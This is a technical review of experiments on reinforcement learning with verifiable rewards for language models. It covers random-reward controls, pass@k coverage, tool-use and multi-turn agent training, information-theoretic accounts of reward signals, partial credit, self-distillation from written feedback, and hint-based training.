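Researchers can test how much of a gain comes from the verifier by replacing its verdicts with random ones. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 points with rewards for wrong answers, and 21.4 points with random rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from the wrong-answer or random rewards.

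A correct pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one bit of information about an attempt, and a random one provides none. So most of this model's improvement cannot have come from learning which answers were right. The researchers trace much of it to code reasoning, which was already the more accurate style for this model and became more frequent during training. Nguyen and colleagues saw the opposite shift, toward ordinary language. Training made an existing style dominant in both experiments, though they used different data and rewards.

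Random rewards can have a consistent effect because clipping, which limits each update, does not affect all tokens equally. Without clipping, random advantages should cancel out on average. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 90% can fall to its lower limit of 72% but can never reach its upper limit of 108%. Clipping therefore limits some decreases in its probability but no increases, so likely tokens tend to become more likely. In the paper, the gain from random rewards disappeared when clipping was switched off.

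This control matters for many other results because Qwen2.5 models are among the most commonly used in RLVR experiments. A higher first-attempt score from one of these models doesn't show that it learned any mathematics from the reward. The effect seen with random rewards is less likely to explain gains on the nested string functions, because the model has to compute an exact output and has no better-practised style to switch to.

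### Task, budget and starting model

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 9 mathematics problems and 39 others, from groups of similar size. It also lost 62 mathematics problems and 113 others, so switching to tasks outside mathematics is not enough to produce a net gain. The clearest gains came from puzzles with a regular structure, which training can break down into steps that a model already performs fairly well. A reward can make a model more likely to give a fact it sometimes recalls, but it does not supply facts missing from the weights. On SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, the earlier ProRL checkpoint gained 3 questions and lost 26.

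The number of attempts can also reverse a conclusion, as in the earlier graph-colouring example. On the dice puzzle, ProRL solved every problem with 256 attempts while the base model solved only 36%, but with 8,192 attempts the base model solved them all too. On family relationships, ProRL was far ahead with one attempt but behind with 128.

The length of training also matters. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5B model through 300 steps of DAPO, with 256 samples per problem. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, the model solved slightly more problems than before training at some intermediate points, but fewer at the end. On OlympiadBench, its pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. ProRL's much longer run also ended with a net loss on the ordinary tests, so neither stopping early nor training longer reliably prevents the loss.

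The starting model and its earlier training probably explain much of the rest. Zhou and Li compared two kinds of 7B model on six mathematics tests. GRPO training applied directly to a Qwen2.5 base model raised average pass@1 from 37.9% to 51.0%, but pass@64 only from 75.4% to 76.0%. OLMo-3 had first gone through supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred and rejected answers. RLVR then raised its pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, and its first calculations remained nearly as varied as before. This result from a newer model is evidence that accuracy and coverage can rise together, though 64 samples are too few to show much about rare solutions. The two models also differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

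Evidence is mixed on whether larger models lose less from this training. In the counts by Wu and colleagues, the 14B models lost about 1% of the problems they had solved before training, while ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 7%. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with more severe shrinkage in their larger models, though these had at most 7 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues' 32B base model still had a clear lead on Minerva.

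None of these experiments compares a 2026 frontier model with its own base model. These frontier models have had far more reinforcement learning, on a wider range of tasks, than the open models tested so far. A direct comparison would require access to the base model and thousands of samples per problem, and companies rarely release the base versions of their largest proprietary models.

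## Training with rewards in a tool environment

When a model trains with a search engine, a Python interpreter or a game, each attempt contains text the model did not write. A reward can then teach the model when to ask for such text and how to use it. Several papers report that this kind of training enlarges the set of problems a model can solve, unlike much of the text-only training in the previous section. The most direct test of this claim uses only a few questions.

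### Which tokens the reward changes

As with tool calls, a trajectory's probability P(τ) multiplies the model's probabilities for its own text by the environment's probabilities for its replies. Only the model's factors depend on the weights, so the environment's factors vanish from the gradient:

∇ log P(τ) = Σ ∇ log π(a_t | h_t),

where π(a_t | h_t) is the model's probability for action a_t after everything that came before it, h_t.

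In practice, the software masks the tool results, keeping them in the context but leaving them out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Without the mask, a successful attempt would train the model to write search results itself, and a failed one would train it to assign a lower probability to the results even if they were accurate. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, trained small models with a Python interpreter and report that masking made training much less likely to collapse.

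The masked text still shapes what the model learns, because every later action depends on it. Suppose each training problem requires looking up a different six-digit code. The reward then reinforces making the call and copying the result, which also works for codes the model never saw in training.

Tool results can also destabilise training, because they may contain text the model would never have written itself. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* links them to the model's tendency to produce extremely unlikely tokens afterwards. In its experiments, training collapsed when it used each batch of attempts for four updates, but was stable when it drew fresh attempts for every update.

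Long trajectories also make it harder to assign credit. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so a pointless search in a successful attempt gets as much reinforcement as the search that found the answer.

### Counting attempts and rounds

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) consider the question "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" To answer it, a model has to search for the film, read the director's name and then search for that person. They argue that if the model is allowed only one search per attempt, no number of attempts can make up for the missing second search.

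Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds of interaction. They estimate it for each T in the same way as pass@k, and it equals pass@k when T = 0.

Zhai and colleagues also offer a proof that a higher T can never lower the score, because a model can leave extra rounds unused. Their own results contradict this. On one set of questions, the untrained model's first-attempt accuracy fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five. A model with rounds left may keep searching when it should answer, so T changes the model's behaviour as well as limiting its rounds. Lin and Xu's proof about tools has a similar gap.

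### Two-step questions with one search tool

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with one tool, which returns the best match among ten paragraphs. Two of the paragraphs contain the facts needed for the answer. The 200 training questions came from HotPotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts. Half were two-step questions like the one about Film X, and half were comparisons that need two independent lookups.

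Zhai and colleagues trained one copy of the model with GRPO, allowing it up to five searches and rewarding only answers that matched the correct one. They trained another copy on the same 200 questions with supervised fine-tuning, using one worked example per question. They built these examples from a fixed template, using HotPotQA's notes on which paragraphs hold the evidence.

The test had 100 new questions of each kind and 100 mathematics problems without the tool. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

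| Test | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions, up to 5 searches | 77 | 81 | 73 |
| Comparison questions, up to 5 searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 89 |

The next table breaks down the results on two-step questions by the number of searches allowed.

| Searches allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
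|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| 1 | 67 | 71 | 54 |
| 2 | 76 | 80 | 72 |
| 3 | 76 | 78 | 75 |
| 5 | 77 | 81 | 73 |

The base model solved 74 more questions when allowed five searches instead of none, while reinforcement learning added 4. The 74 is probably inflated, because the prompt tells the model to search, and it seems to have often given no usable answer when it couldn't search. Many comparison questions have only two plausible answers, so blind guessing would solve far more than the 6 of 100 that the base model solved in 64 attempts without searching. Going from one search to five still added 10 questions, more than twice the gain from training.

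The base model solved 67 of the two-step questions with a single search, which the Film X argument seems to rule out. It may have supplied the linking name without searching for it, found the second paragraph directly, or guessed the answer. A nationality, for example, is easy to guess in 64 tries.

### Five questions gained, one lost

After reinforcement learning, five two-step questions became solvable and one stopped being solvable, for a net gain of four. If training had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time (two-sided sign test). Nine questions were solvable only by the model trained with reinforcement learning, and one only by the fine-tuned model. If the two kinds of training had the same effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The evidence that the two kinds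 of training differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning improved on the base model.

Zhai and colleagues describe the expansion as substantial on two-step questions and small on comparisons, but each type had five gains and one loss. Together they had ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. This is weak evidence because the two types were pooled after the results were seen, but it suggests some real gain. The equal counts also weaken the claim that the gain is specific to questions whose second search depends on the first.

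The paper's confidence intervals for two-step questions are 2 to 8 for gains and 1 to 5 for losses. They come from simulated repeats of the 64 attempts on the same questions, so they leave out variation between training runs. A checkpoint from 150 training steps earlier in the same run solved 78 two-step questions, one more than the base model. A separate run, which ended early and added a small bonus for retrieving new combinations of paragraphs, also solved 78.

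More varied sampling might explain part of the gain. On two-step questions, first-attempt accuracy fell from 36.3% to 33.5% after reinforcement learning, although the training rewards first-attempt accuracy. The number of different search sequences in 64 attempts rose from 40 to 46 per question. A higher temperature could produce the same pattern, but Zhai and colleagues did not vary the temperature, and they count this among the most important missing tests.

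Supervised fine-tuning cut the number of different search sequences to 15. The fine-tuned model gained three two-step questions and lost seven. Zhai and colleagues attribute the nine-to-one split to the learning signal because both models trained on the same questions. However, reinforcement learning also involved far more training, using 16,000 of the model's own attempts over 55 hours, while fine-tuning made three passes over 200 examples in 12 minutes. More varied examples might have done less damage. On comparison questions, the fine-tuned model had the best first-attempt accuracy, at 39.8%, compared with 27.8% after reinforcement learning and 18.6% for the base model.

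### What "expansion" means here

The paper defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model cannot solve with any number of attempts. No experiment could show this for a model sampled without truncation, and 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%. The paper's explanation of the gain also conflicts with its definition. It concludes that training moved probability towards successful strategies in the base model's distribution "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". If the base model already had those strategies, it would solve the same problems with enough attempts.

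Some of the evidence for this reweighting is good. Both models stopped improving much after two searches, so training did not teach longer chains of searches. In all five questions gained through training, the base model had found the paragraph with the linking name but failed to write the right second query from it. The trained model usually copied the name from the paragraph into its query.

Other evidence is weaker. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's successful attempts was 2.07 for search queries and 3.08 for reasoning, which Zhai and colleagues take as a sign that the change lies in the reasoning. But queries often repeat names from the question, so they may be easier to predict in any model's output. Zhai and colleagues also had each model write answers from the other's search results. The four combinations of model and search results each got between 10 and 12 answers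 right, too few to separate the contributions of searching and reasoning.

Here, "expansion" means that a new sequence of familiar steps became common enough to appear within 64 attempts. The facts in the answers came from the paragraphs, which the base model could also access.

### Turn limits and recovery from mistakes

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied PASS@(k,T) to four other environments: a grid game with holes in the ice, programming over several turns, calls to software functions, and database queries. The table gives results, in per cent, for Qwen3-8B with eight attempts per problem. The full limit ranged from 10 to 70 turns, and the prompt included the number of turns remaining.

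| Environment | Base, quarter of the turns | Trained, quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid game (FrozenLake) | 34.0 | 31.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| Programming (DeepCoder-MT) | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| Function calls (BFCL) | 4.8 | 3.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| Databases (InterCode-SQL) | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

GRPO training improved performance in every environment when the model had its full number of turns, but reduced it in every environment when the model had a quarter as many. The trained models also stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as expansion, though eight attempts alone would be too few to support that interpretation.

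To find out where the gain came from, the researchers put the smaller Qwen3-4B and its trained version in identical situations and sampled 16 actions from each. They scored grid moves by calculating the best possible continuation, and programs by the share of unit tests passed. The trained model's actions were better in only 43% of the grid situations and 47% of the programming ones. After a deliberately inserted mistake, these shares rose to 66% and 67%. Starting from such a mistake, the trained model solved 38.5% of the programming tasks, and the base model solved 22.9%.

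Recovery can make a large difference over a long task. In the earlier ten-step example, a model with 90% reliability per step finishes 35% of the time. If it can repair half of its mistakes, the rate rises to 60%. The repairs take extra turns, which would explain why the gain disappears when turns are scarce.

The turn limit during training also affects the model's score. Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with a randomly chosen limit for each group of attempts. When tested with a quarter of the turns, Qwen3-8B's programming score rose from 31.5% to 45.5%, above the base model's, and its score with all the turns stayed about the same. The earlier loss therefore came from how they had trained the model, and training with rewards can avoid it.

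In a further test on command-line tasks, individual actions were also fairly typical of the base model, but whole successful trajectories were about 10^99 times more probable under the trained model than under the base model. This fits the idea that the trained model combines familiar steps in ways the base model rarely does. However, the calculation includes all the written reasoning, so many small changes in wording could also produce an enormous ratio.

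### Planning a trip

Training with rewards depends on the model succeeding some of the time, and on long tasks it may never succeed. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models on TravelPlanner, where a model looks up flights, hotels and other details before writing an itinerary. An itinerary counts as a success only if it stays within the budget, meets the user's other requirements and follows a set of common-sense rules. The 7B model succeeded in 0.1% of cases, so GRPO would rarely have had a success to reinforce.

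The researchers therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on 1,198 successful trajectories from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which averaged about nine tool calls each. They then trained with GRPO on 1,000 other travel requests. The table gives first-attempt success in per cent and average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions, which the models answered with a Wikipedia search tool. The researchers used the same reward to train all the models in the last column of each group. It gave separate points for meeting all the common-sense rules and for meeting all the user's requirements.

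| Model size | Travel: base | Travel: fine-tuned | Travel: then GRPO | Questions: base | Questions: fine-tuned | Questions: then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.0 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 25.6 |
| 3B | 0.0 | 12.2 | 48.2 | 13.4 | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| 7B | 0.1 | 19.7 | 58.9 | 18.1 | 41.9 | 42.9 |

Most of the improvement in travel planning came after the demonstrations, but the demonstrations made it possible by giving the model a starting point from which it could learn from rewards. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still scored close to zero there after extensive reinforcement learning, so they added expert demonstrations.

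The travel results don't show how far the solvable set grew, because they count only one attempt per request.

### Learning to use Python

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* separates the effect of a code tool from the effect of training. It tested Qwen3 reasoning models on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, with and without Python. The training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's trajectories, then reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The table gives first-attempt accuracy in per cent.

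| Model | No Python | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 58.5 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-30B before training | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 71.0 | 82.5 |

Before training, access to Python lowered accuracy, even though the 4B model averaged only 0.07 calls per attempt and the 30B model made practically none. The instructions about the tool must therefore have disturbed their reasoning. After training, the tool added 12 to 13 points, while training without it added only 4 to 5. Most of the gain thus required both training and the tool, which supports the earlier suspicion that Lin and Xu's results mixed the two effects. However, the table doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of rewards, or cover problems that need many attempts.

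Fine-tuning on tool trajectories alone lowered the 4B model's accuracy without Python from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its responses reached the length limit. The model still wrote programs and invented their output. Mixing in text-only examples brought accuracy back up to 49.0%.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports that both average accuracy and pass@k rose by more than 10% on two AIME competitions during reinforcement learning with tools, and contrasts this with text-only training. However, a gain of 10 points on each competition is only three problems.

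A comparison with text-only training can also make the tool's contribution look small. Li and colleagues raised a 1.5B model's average on five mathematics tests from 50.5% after fine-tuning to 58.3% after reinforcement learning with Python. DeepScaleR, a model of the same size trained with rewards on text alone, scored 56.3% without a tool. The two models had different training data, so the two-point gap is only a rough estimate of the tool's contribution.

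Rewards can also teach a model which information to request. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, added new outputs to a model's vocabulary that directly operate a tool. One task was to sort hidden numbers by comparing or swapping two at a time. Four numbers have 24 possible orders, so any reliable method needs at least five comparisons in the worst case, and the model can't get their results by reasoning alone. The trained model sorted four numbers perfectly, using a procedure the researchers describe as competitive with classical algorithms.

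At first, each new output had roughly the same probability as the word that describes it. When every attempt at a problem failed, the software copied the attempts, forced the model to use a tool at a plausible point in each copy, and rewarded any improvement. This let the model learn from problems where ordinary GRPO would have had no difference in reward to learn from. The actions were new to the model, but sorting methods are common in textbooks and code, so it may have adapted a procedure it already knew.

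### Transfer to other tools and environments

Skills learned in one environment don't reliably carry over to another. In early experiments by Liu and colleagues, scores in environments left out of training fell as scores in the training environment rose. In their main experiments, they trained a model in one of four environments and tested it in the other three, with three repetitions. The environments were an online shop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, household tasks (ALFWorld) and SciWorld.

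Surface similarity between environments predicted transfer poorly. Training on Sokoban helped more in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms. Liu and colleagues found that transfer was better from environments with more information in each observation and harder planning. Four environments are too few to establish this pattern, but the researchers also tested one of these factors directly by adding irrelevant details to the observations during training, which improved results in other environments. Having the model reason step by step also helped preserve its performance elsewhere, even when it didn't improve results in the training environment.

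The models trained on travel planning were also tested on factual questions, which required a different tool. As the table above shows, GRPO on travel requests more than doubled the fine-tuned 1.5B model's accuracy on these questions, but added only one point for the 7B model, where fine-tuning had already produced nearly all of the gain. The reward that gave the 7B model its highest travel-planning success rate, 62.8%, lowered its accuracy on factual questions from 41.9% to 36.7%. When Wu, Sun and colleagues increased the number of travel requests used to train the 3B model from 1,000 to 2,000, its travel-planning success rate rose by less than a point and its accuracy on factual questions fell by nearly three points.

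Transfer seems easier when the tool stays the same. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* trained its models only on mathematics, yet the 4B model rose from 27.5% to 42.0% on the science test FrontierScience, and the 30B model rose from 61.5% to 73.2% on LiveCodeBench. But the lower scores come from the original models without Python, so part of each gain may come from simply having the tool. In the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, training on search did not change the number of mathematics problems solved without a tool, which stayed at 84, with three gained and three lost.

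## Graded rewards, written feedback and human demonstrations in training

Most of the training described so far marked each attempt only as right or wrong. Other signals carry more information. A test suite can show how many tests a program passed, an error message can identify the faulty line, and a person can write out a whole solution. These signals can get training started on problems where every attempt fails and a pass-or-fail reward therefore gives no gradient. But a more informative signal doesn't always lead to more learning. In one experiment below, training on complete human solutions made a model worse at competition mathematics.

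### How much a signal can tell the learner

Information theory measures a signal by the uncertainty it removes. If attempts succeed with probability p, a verdict of right or wrong carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. The value peaks at one bit when p is 0.5. It is close to zero when the learner almost always fails, because another failure is no surprise. A score with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits. A demonstration carries the sum of its tokens' surprises, where a token's surprise is −log₂ of the probability the learner gave it.

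| Signal | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Verdict at a success rate of 0.001 | 0.011 bits |
| Verdict at a success rate of 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Number of tests passed out of ten | 3.5 bits |
| Error message of 50 tokens | 25 bits |
| Demonstration of 1,000 tokens | 500 bits |

The figure for ten tests assumes that all eleven scores are equally likely. The last two rows assume an average surprise of half a bit per token, or a typical token probability of about 71%.

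The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares two training signals in bits per sample, using an answer one token long. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a one in 100,000 chance of guessing the answer. Seeing the right answer gives it 16.6 bits, while a verdict on whether its guess is right gives 0.00018 bits on average. The verdict can't be more informative than the answer, since anyone who knows the answer can work out the verdict. But Patel's formulas assign the verdict more bits once the success rate exceeds 50%, because they compare the surprise of one outcome, a right answer, with the average surprise over two, right and wrong.

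The gap is widest on long tasks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which OpenAI's older model o3 completed half the time. The essay offers, as a reasonable guess, that each attempt takes more than a million tokens of output. If so, a verdict provides less than one bit of information per million tokens.

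Experiments in *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, fit this accounting. They compare full training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Reinforcement learning on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, gives a model at most 320,000 bits, one for the verdict on each attempt. The smallest add-on for Llama-3.1-8B, with 3 million parameters, learned as well as the full model, which has 8 billion. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, small add-ons fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. At 500 bits each, 640 demonstrations would carry as much information as all 320,000 verdicts.

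All these figures are upper limits, because they measure how unpredictable a signal is, and only part of that unpredictability may concern the task. A verdict from a coin flip has an entropy of one bit but carries no information about the model's answer, as in the earlier experiment with random rewards. Much of a demonstration's 500 bits reflects wording, such as whether a solution starts with "First" or "Let". If a 1,000-token text reveals the six-digit lock code from the earlier example, only about 20 of its bits help to open the lock. The learning algorithm may also waste information, as GRPO does when it gives every token of an attempt the same advantage.

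*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that reinforcement learning works so well because the few bits it provides all concern success. Pretraining uses its bits to predict every next token, and most of those tokens hardly matter for any given task. On this view, a few relevant bits are enough when the model already has most of a skill, but far too few to learn a language from scratch. The essay reports no experiments of its own.

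### Partial credit on an unfamiliar puzzle

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested graded rewards on puzzles that a model could hardly have memorised. They rewrote Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game, in a text language of their own. Robots carry strips of coloured tape, and the player designs a factory that accepts some robots and rejects others. One kind of part removes a colour from the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and the other kind adds a colour to the end. In a family of puzzles called HAS, the factory must accept the robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

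Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles with 128 samples. The researchers trained it on 742 of them and held out 100 for evaluation. Training stalled when the model was rewarded only for passing every test. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, and fewer than 0.01% of attempts passed every test. The successful run started with the share of tests passed as a warm-up, then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded for about 450 steps after the switch. The success rate then rose sharply, and the model solved nearly all the held-out puzzles.

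Partial credit helps because failed attempts can still get different scores. Suppose none of 16 programs passes all ten tests, but 12 pass three tests and 4 pass seven. GRPO then gives the better programs an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would give all 16 an advantage of zero. However, a program with a higher score isn't necessarily closer to a solution. If half of the tests require rejecting the robot, a factory that rejects every robot scores 50% without reading any tape. Such shortcuts may explain why the share of tests passed stopped rising.

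Some attempts probably succeeded during the long plateau after the switch. The model made 768 attempts per step, or about 346,000 over 450 steps. If only one in 10,000 passed every test, there would still have been about 35 complete solutions, each with a large advantage in its group. Once such solutions appear in most groups, every step reinforces them and the model improves quickly.

The untrained model's 128 failures on a single HAS puzzle are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%, so they don't prove that it could never solve one. But if it failed 128 times on each of the family's 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was probably below 0.023%. In that case, training raised the rate more than 4,000-fold and did far more than refine something the model already did occasionally.

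It is harder to show that the method itself was new to the model. Sun and colleagues argue that the game's two kinds of parts demand unusual strategies. But the prompt explains the language, and computer science textbooks teach how to detect a sequence by moving through a chain of states. The model may have learned to express a familiar idea in an unfamiliar notation, which would make the result a new combination of known parts.

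Sun and colleagues also got the model past the plateau without a graded reward. In another run, they trained it on basic puzzles, then on a family of problems about matching patterns, and then on HAS, which it mastered almost completely. When they replaced the middle family with one of similar difficulty about comparing numbers, the model made little progress on HAS, so the easier problems had to share some structure with the harder ones. Reusing the model's past successes made the sudden rise come earlier but slowed the final climb. Adding the failed tests to the context and letting the model try again also made the rise come earlier, but it made training less stable.

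The warm-up failed on PREPEND, a harder puzzle family. The share of tests passed rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never passed every test on any puzzle.

The researchers studied transfer with a different task, writing programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon. They trained the model for 300 steps on six basic variants, such as a rotating container or added gravity. The base model already solved some of these problems, so they used a pass-or-fail reward from the start. The table shows how often the trained model's programs passed every test.

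| Test problems | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained variants, basic | 70–85% |
| Trained variants, easy | 50–75% |
| Trained variants, medium | 15–50% |
| Trained variants, hard | below 10% |
| Pairs of variants the model had only trained on separately | 60–70% |
| Special starting positions that make the motion repeat exactly | near 0% |

The result on the combined variants is the most striking, since the base model solved almost none of them. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easy to combine because the model can merge two pieces of simulation code without a new idea. The repeating motions do require a new idea, and training didn't improve the model's results on them. None of these tests involved the HAS puzzles, so they don't show how far a skill transfers when the model starts with almost no successes.

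### Training on written feedback

A score shows that one program is better than another, but an error message can show where a program went wrong. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use such messages to change the weights. Suppose the task is a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, the model writes range(1, n + 1), and the feedback is "Don't include n." Training then works as follows:

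1. The model writes its answer without any feedback.
2. The environment returns the feedback. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the software adds that solution.
3. The same model reads the problem with the feedback and recalculates the probability of every token in the original answer. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. The algorithm moves the model's probabilities without feedback towards its probabilities with feedback.

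The advantage of a token is

A = log [π(token | problem, feedback, text so far) / π(token | problem, text so far)].

If the feedback lowers the probability of "+ 1" from 80% to 10%, that token gets an advantage of −2.1. The probability of "range" barely changes, so its advantage is close to zero. GRPO would have given both tokens the same penalty.

With this method, Qwen3-8B's score on 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The paper also compares the result with Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5%. But Qwen3-8B seems to have trained on the same 131 problems, with half of the tests held back, which would give it an advantage over Claude Sonnet 4 but not over GRPO.

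The next table shows results for each kind of feedback separately. The middle column gives the model's accuracy before training, when it could read the feedback, and the right-hand column gives its accuracy after 60 training steps, without feedback.

| Feedback | Before training, with feedback | After training, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Test output or error message | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct solution from the model's other attempts | 42.4% | 42.6% |
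| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed attempt itself | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Adding messages from the environment to the model's own correct solutions raised the model's score by almost 6 points. The only outside information in those solutions is the pass-or-fail verdict used to select them, so part of the method's success comes from making better use of that verdict. Including the failed attempt did harm. With it in the context, the untrained model got the same test output as before in 30% of cases, compared with 10% without it. Verma found similar anchoring in repair without training.

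Hübotter and colleagues also averaged the advantages over each answer, so every token in an answer got the same value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO but did clearly worse than the full method. Both the content of the feedback and its assignment to particular tokens therefore matter.

The method depends on the model's ability to use the feedback, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO. Training can also drift, because the model being trained also judges the answers. When the judge used the latest weights directly, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy was 48.8% with a judge frozen at the initial weights and about 50% with one whose weights changed slowly. The trained model ended up more accurate than the initial judge.

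A model can also learn from written feedback before its first success. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one hard problem at a time and counted how often it found a solution within 2,750 attempts. On 19 hard problems it did so in 78% of cases, compared with 72.3% for independent samples from the fixed model and 68.4% for a long conversation that kept past feedback in the context. On the nine hardest, the figures were 53.2%, 41.5% and 35.6%. Each gain over independent sampling amounts to about one problem, and by the paper's definitions the nine are among the 19. One problem was solved only with training, after 321 attempts. The fixed model's failures on it suggest a success rate below about 0.1%.

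Moving a model towards a better-informed version of itself can make it worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that such methods don't guarantee improvement in general, because they ignore how early tokens affect what comes later. Suppose a model opens with approach A 90% of the time and completes it 80% of the time, but can't complete approach B, so it succeeds in 72% of attempts. With feedback, the model can complete both and opens with each half the time. If the original model copies those openings before it learns to complete B, its success rate falls to 40%. The paper proposes a different loss, which trains the model on what the informed version would write at each point the model reaches. Under certain assumptions, a step towards an informed version that performs better then improves the model.

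*Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) changes the informed version's prompt instead. After a failure, the model writes a diagnosis and adds general lessons to a stored playbook, and the prompt includes both. This combines the written memories described earlier with updates to the model's weights.

### Partial solutions as hints

Training can also give a model a hint before it attempts a problem, rather than feedback afterward. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution from which the model could reach the right answer at least once. When none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model with GRPO on equal numbers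 of problems with and without these openings. The reward trained the model to continue from the human text, not to write it.

The table compares this with other uses of the same material. All figures are percentages, and the two right-hand columns give first-attempt accuracy on two competitions, AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Training on the hard problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
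|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Rewards, no hints | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Rewards, with hints on half of the prompts | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Fine-tuning on complete human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning on human openings with the model's own endings | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

Qu and colleagues chose hard problems that the untrained model had failed 128 times in a row, yet it solved 7.4% of them within 16 attempts. The model had been unlucky on some of these problems during selection, which also explains how rewards without hints could produce most of the gain. Hints added almost 10 percentage points to the share of problems solved within 16 attempts and 2 points to the share solved on the first attempt.

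The hard problems in the table are the training problems, so a model could score on them by remembering answers. The competition results are better evidence of a more general gain, but each competition is small, so its scores are uncertain.

Hints helped more when the training set also contained easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems added, first-attempt accuracy on the hard ones was 2.2% without hints and 14.0% with them. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which updates from problems that already earn rewards hold back progress on the rest. Adding an entropy bonus, which pushes a model to vary its tokens, didn't help, and neither did rewarding pass@k directly.

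The researchers think practice with a hint helps the model solve problems without one because reasoning models go back over earlier steps. While continuing from a hint, the model restates parts of it and tries its own versions of them, so it learns to succeed from points it could also reach alone. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or referring to the hint. It then solved more problems with hints and fewer without them, as expected if the explanation is right.

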